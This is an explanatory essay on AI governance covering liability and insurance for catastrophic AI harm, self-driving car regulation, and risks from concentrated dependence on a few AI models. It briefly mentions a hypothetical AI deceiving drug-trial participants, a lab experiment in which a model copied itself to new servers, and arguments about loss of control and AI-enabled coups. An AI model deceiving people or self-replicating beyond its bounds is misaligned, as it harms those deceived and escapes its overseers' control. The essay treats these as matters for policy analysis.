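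For loss of control, the conditions mostly favour regulation, because the harm could exceed any company's assets and its causes could be hard to trace in court. But they don't determine what the regulator should require. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who write on AI governance, want liability to fill gaps until the government has set up meaningful regulation. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps. Much of their disagreement is about whether an agency could write useful rules before anyone knows how to make very capable AI safe.

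### A trillion-dollar harm and a company that cannot pay

Economists call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". A simple model in Shavell's 2008 article shows how this affects safety. A company spends *x* on precautions, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. If an accident would do harm *h*, the total expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for all the harm bears this full cost, so the spending that is cheapest for the company is also best for society. A company with assets *A*, smaller than *h*, can lose only *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* and spends too little on precautions.

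Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the company responsible has $100 billion in assets, its expected liability is $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm.

Now suppose that $200 million of extra safety work would halve the probability to 0.05%. The work would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million, so it is worth doing. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $50 million, so a company that looked only at its own finances would refuse. It would refuse even if the harm were $10 trillion, because it could still lose no more than $100 billion.

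When some companies escape liability, the usual remedy is to raise the damages for those that don't. If only half of those responsible ever have to pay, courts can double the damages to restore the incentive. But this doesn't help when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, since a company that can't pay $1 trillion can't pay $2 trillion either. Shavell lists other responses to this judgment-proof problem, including safety regulation, criminal liability and minimum asset requirements for anyone who engages in the dangerous activity.

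Executives at real companies worry about liability, but also about their reputations, their investors and, in the worst scenarios, their own lives. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. Trout is more concerned that companies race for market share and that each has a reason to underinvest in safety research that would also benefit its competitors. But Trout tests the developers' ability to pay against the most that commercial insurers would cover, which is far less than $1 trillion. The finding that developers can pay is therefore reassuring about large accidents but not about the catastrophe in the example.

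Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe even if the catastrophe doesn't happen. In one hypothetical case, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which has an expected cost of $2 billion. Each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, so the company would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

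Punitive damages for near misses would give companies a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of. But the method works only if near misses occur and someone recognises them. If only one in ten equally dangerous uses ended in a lawsuit, Shavell's reasoning about companies that escape liability would require raising the award from $2 billion to $20 billion. American courts would have trouble awarding even $2 billion, because they usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to grant a large multiple of the ordinary damages. An award of $2 billion would be 200 times the ordinary damages in this case. Weil thinks legislatures could change these rules, but acknowledges that the method fails for catastrophes that come without warning.

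### How far would insurance close the gap?

Insurance would add little money at this scale. Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. With the company's own $100 billion in assets, victims could recover at most $120 billion. Expected liability would rise from $100 million for the company alone to $120 million for the company and its insurers together, still only 12% of the expected harm. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus in total, but they also need it to pay claims for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

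Standalone AI liability policies offer far less cover. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude losses from critical infrastructure failures, as Trout notes, so they would not cover some of the catastrophes that worry governments most.

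Insurers' reluctance is understandable. Knight's fire insurer could predict its losses because houses mostly burn down independently. One fault in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims at once. The newsletter article *The coverage gap* quotes an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who spoke to the Financial Times. The executive thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company but could not price a failure that hit all of a model's business users together.

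Insurance might still make companies safer even if it doesn't cover the whole loss. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it. In Shavell's model, insurance gives the company the right incentive if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't observe this, insurance gives the company less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer of frontier AI would therefore need to evaluate models, as a licensing agency would.

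Trout thinks a specialist insurer could do it and wants a law requiring a few large developers to buy cover for catastrophic accidents. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it covers, so that each would have a stake in the others' safety. The law would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from such a market.

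Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. But Trout would cap developers' liability for a narrow class of catastrophes, as American law does for nuclear power, and Weil objects that the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for very capable AI. The threat of paying for the worst outcomes is meant to make AI companies look for a way, and a cap would weaken that threat.

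Another proposal, published by Lawfare, would make frontier companies jointly liable when one of them causes catastrophic damage it cannot pay for. Five companies with $100 billion each could together cover half of a trillion-dollar loss. They would also have a strong reason to watch each other, though a careful company might resent paying for damage caused by a reckless rival.

### Mandates, cost tests and definitions

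Even a government that has settled on an instrument may lack the legal power to use it, because an agency can act only within the authority a legislature has given it. A transport regulator can usually order a recall of dangerous cars, but an employment ministry generally can't order a company to withdraw an AI model because it threatens jobs. Parson suggests giving expert bodies more power to decide which technologies and uses a regulation covers, so that the law can adapt as knowledge improves. Elected politicians would then decide less, and Parson admits that this raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

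Many governments require officials to show that a rule is worth its burden. In the United States, executive agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. Under the principle of proportionality in the EU's treaties, a law may not go further than its aim requires. Both tests are hard to apply when nobody knows the probability of the harm.

A rule that costs $200 million and halves a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it passes a cost-benefit test. If the chance was 0.01%, the rule prevents only $50 million and fails. Officials have no statistics from which to estimate the chance. If they enter zero because nothing has happened yet, every rule fails, and if they enter 1%, very expensive rules pass. The debate over precaution is partly about what to do when the result depends so heavily on a guess.

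Definitions are also hard to write because a statute stays the same while the technology changes. A definition based on today's chatbots may not cover an agent that controls other programs, and a broad definition of AI may cover an ordinary spreadsheet. A fixed compute threshold is easier to check, but it becomes outdated as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. Parson proposes adopting controls early and giving officials the power to tighten, loosen or redirect them later. That makes mistakes easier to correct, but it leaves companies less certain about what the law will require.

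### Does AI need new rules?

Omaar and Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, doubt that most concerns about AI need their own rules. They sort 28 concerns by the response they think each deserves.

| Recommended response | Concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation specific to AI | 4 | Government surveillance, safety risks |
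| General regulation | 6 | Data breaches, help with making bioweapons |
| Policy specific to AI, without regulation | 8 | New biological threats, superintelligence |
| General policy, without regulation | 5 | Displacement of blue-collar and white-collar workers |
| Nothing new | 5 | Mass unemployment, control of the market by firms with key inputs |

A stolen medical record does the same damage whether a thief took it from a chatbot or a hospital database, so a general law on data breaches protects more people than one that covers only AI. A general law also doesn't depend on a definition of AI that may soon be out of date.

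The approach is less convincing for harms without precedent. Omaar and Castro describe the existential risks of superintelligence as hypothetical and, for now, unprovable, and compare them with the possibility of hostile extraterrestrials. They recommend a research institute that would seek agreement on how to recognise and test for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The comparison with extraterrestrials is weak because several companies are trying to build very capable AI, and a government can inspect their work. Parts of the worry can also be tested, as in the laboratory experiment in which a model copied itself to new servers. Such experiments don't establish that a catastrophe is likely, but they do show that "unprovable" is too strong.

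Advocates of new rules can also point out that existing law favors speed over safety. In the trillion-dollar example, it leaves a company facing a tenth of the expected cost of its decisions, which amounts to a subsidy for taking the risk. Some decisions are also irreversible. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's published weights, no agency can recall every copy. Parson makes a similar point about gene-editing kits, which were on sale for about $200. When a dangerous capability spreads that widely, a government has to intervene earlier, during research and development, or accept the consequences.

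Omaar and Castro are right that officials can't yet write a good design standard against loss of control, and Weil is right that a bad one could do harm. But governments can offer more than research. A duty to report dangerous test results, or to hold a minimum level of assets before deploying a high-risk model, doesn't require anyone to know what a safe design looks like. A legislature would still need to define which models each duty covers and provide an authority able to enforce it, but it can do both before the harm occurs.

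## How did self-driving car decisions become a regulated risk?

In the 2010s, much of the public debate about self-driving cars was about a hypothetical crash in which a car's brakes fail and its software has to choose between killing people crossing the road and killing its own passengers. Philosophers had long argued over a similar puzzle, the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The car version seemed to be a matter for governments because a manufacturer would make the choice in advance for every car it sold.

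### Whom should the car hit?

The largest attempt to find out what the public wanted was an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and chose the one they preferred, usually for 13 crashes. The game varied nine factors, including how many people would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

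Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over everything else in the scenes, a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's (roughly three in four, compared with one in four). Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men and executives over homeless people. Their own age, sex, income, politics and religion barely changed these results. Results differed more between countries, which fell into three broad clusters.

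The Moral Machine game didn't let players answer that the car should treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simplified version with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain and gave half of them that option. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. The pattern held for most personal features in a second study with different wording, although 53.1% still wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. So the Moral Machine mainly shows whom people would sacrifice if they had to pick, which is a poor guide to what they want a government to permit.

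Another objection is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody can estimate how often they occur, since drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them, and that society needs an agreed rule however rare they are. This justifies having a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule deserves much of a regulator's time. A real dilemma requires a car to detect everyone in its path, calculate that it can't avoid them all, and still have enough control to choose between outcomes, but a car that detects so much so early can usually brake.

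Awad and colleagues also mention the more ordinary problem that a self-driving car routinely divides risk among the people around it, even when nobody has to die. For example, a car that gives a lorry more room may pass closer to a cyclist.

### Germany's ban on weighing people

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its rules in 2017, a year before the Moral Machine results came out. According to Awad and colleagues, these were the first official guidelines on the ethical choices of self-driving cars. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether manufacturers may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many.

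Awad and colleagues thought Rule 9 clashed with public opinion and warned of a backlash if a car sacrificed a child. Bigman and Gray's results suggest the clash is much smaller, because most people chose equal treatment when that was an option.

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless cars in approved areas, supervised by a person who can switch them off remotely. Section 1e requires these cars to have a system for avoiding accidents. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. A car that fails these requirements can't get an operating permit, so a principle from an ethics commission became a legal duty within four years.

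The duty is unusually easy to meet. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally by ignoring their sex, age and class, or by failing to detect these features. A manufacturer can therefore comply without solving the trolley problem. The ban applies only to the choice of a victim, though. Well before that point, a car should still take age into account and slow down near a child, as a careful driver would, because children run into the road.

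### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain based its self-driving law on the standards of ordinary driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 received Royal Assent on 20 May, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the transport secretary to draw up safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer with them than without. The standard resembles one in existing British criminal law, which makes it an offence to drive worse than a competent and careful driver would.

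The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the standard is higher than that of the average human driver because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted machines to meet a higher one. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one, it would go beyond the draft international rules, and it would delay the safety benefits. The last reason assumes that self-driving cars will be safer, which the department infers mostly from American data.

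The department's ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services. None of them covers how a vehicle should choose whom to harm. The sixth comes closest, saying that a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users" and try to minimise harm when something goes wrong. This principle addresses the everyday problem of how to divide risk among road users, and officials can check it against casualty figures for cyclists or pedestrians.

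The act also moves responsibility for how the car drives itself from the person in the driver's seat to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". A person who can take over, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take control when the car signals them to. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for problems. Under a 2018 act, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer without first proving that the software was defective, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer.

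Little of this has been tried. The 2018 act applied only to vehicles on an official list, which was still empty in June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). The main part of the 2024 act to take effect so far is a permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses, which opened on 15 May 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London that September without using the scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A human driver has to sit behind the wheel and stays legally responsible for the whole journey. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process.

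The drivers were still there on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The safety principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the responsible minister's announcement (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government expects the full framework late that year, more than three years after the act became law.

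### 275 million miles without a death

It might seem simpler to drive the cars for long enough and count the deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how long that would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a self-driving car is exactly that dangerous. If *r* is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, that chance must be at most 5%:

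*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and that distance is enough only if no one dies. With one death, the same formula gives about 435 million miles. Where human drivers are safer, the cars must drive further. At half the American death rate, the 275 million miles become 550 million. Miles driven with an old version of the software may also be little evidence of how safe an updated version is.

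Less serious events are more common, so they require much less driving.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. The Department for Transport reached a similar view when people asked for a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and collision figures only become available after the decision to authorise a car. The department will therefore test how the cars behave in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The British driving test agency has already helped adapt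 the framework its examiners use for human drivers.

A behavioural test is quicker, but it is less reliable for software than for people. An examiner who watches a person handle a few junctions can reasonably assume that the person will also recognise a road closed for repairs, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Software can pass the same test and still fail in situations where no human would.

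### What the fleet data show

The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google and the leading American operator of driverless taxis. The company's research, which the Department for Transport cites, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A separate study of insurance claims covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

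These differences are large, and the insurance study partly checks them because claims don't depend on how Waymo classifies a crash. But both studies used Waymo's data, and the department warns that the findings may not apply to other companies or to British roads. The Transport Committee of the London Assembly, the city's elected scrutiny body, was more sceptical. Its *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that a former head of San Francisco's transport agency questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee was also not convinced that results from American cities would apply to London's complex streets.

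By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, 56.7 million miles is too few to show that a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do. At the American death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have a 54% chance of causing none. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries is therefore much stronger than any evidence so far that it prevents deaths, though it would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious injuries turned out to be unusually deadly.

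### Crash reports and federal rules

The United States has driverless fleets on its roads but no national standard for how well they must drive. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. In July 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* described four new reports from Tesla, including one that the company had to classify as a collision by a remote operator (Walford, 2026). But a regulator can't calculate a crash rate from these reports without also knowing how far each fleet has driven.

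Self-driving car companies face differing state laws, and there is no uniform way to assess the cars' safety, according to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget. NHTSA planned to ask the public in October 2026 how such an assessment should work. It wants to list the skills an automated car needs and develop repeatable tests for each, much as Britain is doing. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

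Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing old rules. It has proposed ending the brake pedal requirement for cars designed never to have a human driver, and it wants to drop or change the requirement for mirrors. Until those changes are final, a company whose car doesn't meet the existing standards needs an exemption. Amazon's Zoox obtained one in summer 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process, and NHTSA opened an investigation, as Techdirt reported in September.

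The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt, has been working towards a common standard for automated driving. The first regulation, in force since 2021, covered systems that keep a car in its motorway lane. A much broader one was still a draft in June 2026, when the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft would require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer would also have to run a safety management system, keep monitoring its cars after sale, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is free from unreasonable risk.

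### The failures that arrived

The failures that regulators have had to deal with were errors in how cars interpreted their surroundings, not choices between lives like those in the Moral Machine. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her but kept changing how it classified her, and the human supposed to be watching the road was looking elsewhere. In 2023, after a collision, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over because it had not recognised that she was underneath.

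Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and stopped using freeways in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told companies to fix a "clear pattern" of cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Kevin Mullin, a member of Congress from the San Francisco area, then introduced a bill to set national standards on the subject. Crash counts may miss the harm done when a driverless car blocks a street and delays an ambulance.

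People were right to fear that software would misjudge traffic and hurt people, though Waymo's cars, at least, have so far done so less often than human drivers. The more specific fear, that cars would have to decide who dies, has not been a practical problem for regulators. None of the failures described here would have fallen under Germany's ban on weighing people against each other. The ban took little effort and may have reassured the public, but a government that had focused only on this dilemma would have been unprepared for the failures involving school buses.

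### Why cars were easier to regulate

An existing standard for human drivers seems to have mattered more than crash data in making the German and British self-driving laws possible. Lawmakers could require a machine to match a careful driver without knowing how the software worked, because courts and driving examiners had applied similar standards to people for decades. Both countries legislated before they had large driverless fleets, so their laws can't have depended on crash statistics. The United States has far more crash data than either and still has no federal test of how well a car drives itself.

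Existing agencies also mattered because they could act without waiting for a new AI law. NHTSA could investigate Tesla, and California could suspend Cruise's permits. In Britain, driverless taxis don't fit the old licensing system, and ministers and London are still arguing about who should be in charge. The government issues the permits, while Transport for London can only give or refuse consent. The London Assembly wants the permit power to move to the city.

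Being able to count crashes helped regulators most after the laws had passed or the cars were on the road. They could see patterns, demand repairs and compare fleets with human drivers. Because a single crash rarely kills more than a few people, a government can let a company start small, watch what happens and withdraw its permit if needed. Officials learned about problems with construction zones and school buses from mistakes the cars made on public roads. This approach would have been much harder to accept if each failure could have killed thousands of people.

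That last advantage shrinks as fleets grow. When a human driver misreads a sign, the mistake affects one car, but thousands of Waymo vehicles had to be recalled because they shared a fault. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) links growing public scrutiny of the cars to Fourth of July traffic jams and malfunctions during power outages in the city. Testing one car at a time could miss what happens when a whole fleet stops at once.

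## Is dependence on a few AI models a risk that governments can regulate?

A fault in one AI model could cause the banks, hospitals and public offices that rely on it to fail at the same time. Governments already have legal powers to address part of this risk, and in July 2026 British financial regulators began to supervise four large cloud companies. But policy documents often use "concentration" to refer to three problems that need different remedies.

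Market power is a supplier's ability to raise prices or shut out customers and competitors because they have no other supplier. Shared failure happens when many services stop or make the same mistake at once because they depend on the same model. Political power is the influence over governments and citizens that someone may gain by controlling the strongest AI systems.

A country can have any of these problems without the others. A fault at a supplier that charges fair prices can still stop half the country's banks. A company with a monopoly on software for drafting wills could overcharge every solicitor without endangering anyone.

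### Who raises each worry, and on what evidence?

Competition authorities worry mainly about market power. In April 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments in AI models that involved the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They described contracts that committed the AI developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for a developer to change cloud supplier and harder for rivals to get computing power, but did not show that customers had paid too much.

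Central banks and financial regulators worry more that a single fault could disrupt many organisations at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted Lloyds Bank, the British tax authority's website and many other services. The fault was in a cloud service rather than an AI model, but many AI models run on the same clouds.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 financial firms in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of those the firms rated highly material. The latter share was 35% in 2024, but the regulators warned that the two surveys are not directly comparable because the respondents differed. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents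 claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for systems they had built. Dependence on critical suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

Most of these figures measure outsourcing, which can be high without concentration if each bank uses a different supplier. The survey's figure for cloud and computing measures concentration more directly, with the three largest suppliers accounting for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. AI models looked less concentrated two years earlier, when the top three suppliers had 44%, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

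In an international survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These figures add up to 168%, so the average respondent used about 1.7 of the three. A firm with two suppliers can switch when one fails only if it has set up both for the same job. A firm that uses one model to detect fraud and another to answer customers has no backup for either.

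Campaign groups and some AI researchers worry about the political power of AI companies. The AI Now Institute, an American research and advocacy organisation, wants strong antitrust enforcement to address the concentration of power in the AI market. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* lists British government agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and $200 million contracts the Pentagon offered AI companies. It argues that the United States, and increasingly Britain, now act as these companies' customers and business partners. The agreements are evidence of close ties, but they don't show that a company has dictated policy.

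*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more extreme version of this worry. They point out that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove this check. The argument doesn't depend on market shares, because a head of government could misuse a military AI system even if ten companies sold similar ones. Nobody has observed such a coup. The OECD lists concentrated power among future risks, but no regulator has a measure of it comparable to the Bank's survey.

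### A market that looks safe on paper

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Suppose four suppliers of AI models have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. If the two smallest suppliers merged, their combined share of 30% would contribute 900 points instead of 500, raising the index to 3,400. The guidelines presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points, so the authority would have a strong initial case for blocking this one.

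Now suppose that twenty suppliers each have 5% of the market. The index would be only 500, which looks very safe, even if all twenty built their products on one underlying model. A fault in that model could affect every customer in the market. An index based on the shares of underlying models would be 100², or 10,000, the highest possible value.

| Market | Index by supplier | Index by underlying model |
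|---|---|---|
| Four suppliers, each with its own model | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Twenty equal suppliers, each with its own model | 500 | 500 |
| Twenty equal suppliers, all using one model | 500 | 10,000 |

The ordinary index is still useful in the last case, since a customer who dislikes one supplier's service has nineteen others to try. But it doesn't measure whether all twenty would fail together, and it misses some market power, because the owner of the underlying model could raise the price for all of them at once. To calculate the index by model, a regulator would have to find out which model each product runs on, and buyers often don't know. In the British survey, 34% of respondents called limited transparency a major constraint on using outside AI systems.

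The survey does allow a rough calculation for cloud and computing. If three suppliers share 79% of the market, they add at least 2,080 points or so to the index, with the minimum occurring when their shares are equal. That is already above the American threshold, though it is only an approximation because the survey counted relationships, not sales.

### Do different models fail independently?

Using more models can make it much less likely that every user is hit at once, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 banks depend on one model that has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. On average, one bank a year is hit. If the banks instead split evenly between four models that fail independently, each with the same 1% chance, the average is still one. The chance that at least some banks are hit in a given year rises from 1% to 3.9%, but the chance that all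 100 are hit falls from 1% to one in a hundred million. A financial regulator would accept more frequent small failures to reduce the risk of all the banks being hit in the same year.

It is a strong assumption that different models make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested it by comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, tested on questions with more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors.

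Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

This makes a second model less useful as a check. A bank might run every question through two models and have an employee review any disagreement. Out of 100 questions that both models get wrong, the employee would see 67 if the errors were random, but only 40 at the agreement rate in the study.

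Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got no interview. Not all of these rejections are unfair, because a weak applicant should do badly with every employer, and the simulation gave all the employers the same job description. Earlier theoretical work even suggests that similar rankings can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

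The study covers wrong answers, not outages. Two companies' data centres may well fail independently even if their models make the same mistakes. The models in the study are also older than those banks use now, though if greater accuracy really does make errors more alike, newer models could share even more of them.

Shared errors may be harder to notice than an outage. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* warned in 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Lenders could then make the same bad loans even though their computers were working normally.

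### Competition law

Merger control lets an authority block a deal or attach conditions to it, but only if the deal counts as a merger. The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company. In 2024 it reached similar decisions about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The CMA did claim jurisdiction when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer, but cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The FTC staff report was a study and imposed no duties.

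Even without a merger, the EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", which are very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers, and restricts how they can favour their own services. The act covers search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. It doesn't list AI models as a separate category, but a model may come under the act as part of a covered service. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether two cloud services, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure, should count as gatekeepers.

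A gatekeeper designation could make it easier for customers to leave a cloud service and for competitors to connect to it. That would help limit market power. It would also indirectly help limit the risk of many firms failing together, since a bank that can move its data cheaply is more likely to keep a second supplier. But a competition authority has no duty to test what happens when a widely used model fails.

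Each authority also has limited reach over companies based elsewhere. Lippoldt (2024), in *AI Innovation Concentration and the Governance Challenge*, found that the leading AI companies were concentrated in a few countries. He mainly recommended an international body to coordinate regulation, because he feared that conflicting national rules would slow the spread of useful technology. A country with no major AI company might worry more about being cut off from foreign models, which coordinated rules would not prevent.

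### Supervising the suppliers of banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but more than a year later the Treasury had not designated any company. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

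The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied on its behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI supplier could be designated if its failure would endanger financial stability. She rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. In her view, financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that created systemic risk, but that risk could grow quickly.

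In July the UK Treasury designated companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. Regulators can now demand information from these companies, assess how well they would recover from a disruption, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The powers cover only the critical services that the companies provide to the financial sector. A hospital using the same cloud service would benefit only if the supplier made improvements for all its customers.

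The Treasury followed the committee's advice on cloud providers but not on companies that mainly develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, even though many financial firms use their models. If a bank reaches one of those models through a designated cloud provider, regulators can ask how the provider would restore the service. They are less able to deal with a model that stays online but gives bad answers, because the regime focuses on resilience and each bank remains responsible for managing the risks of what it buys. That responsibility is hard to meet when so few firms claim to know their suppliers' systems well.

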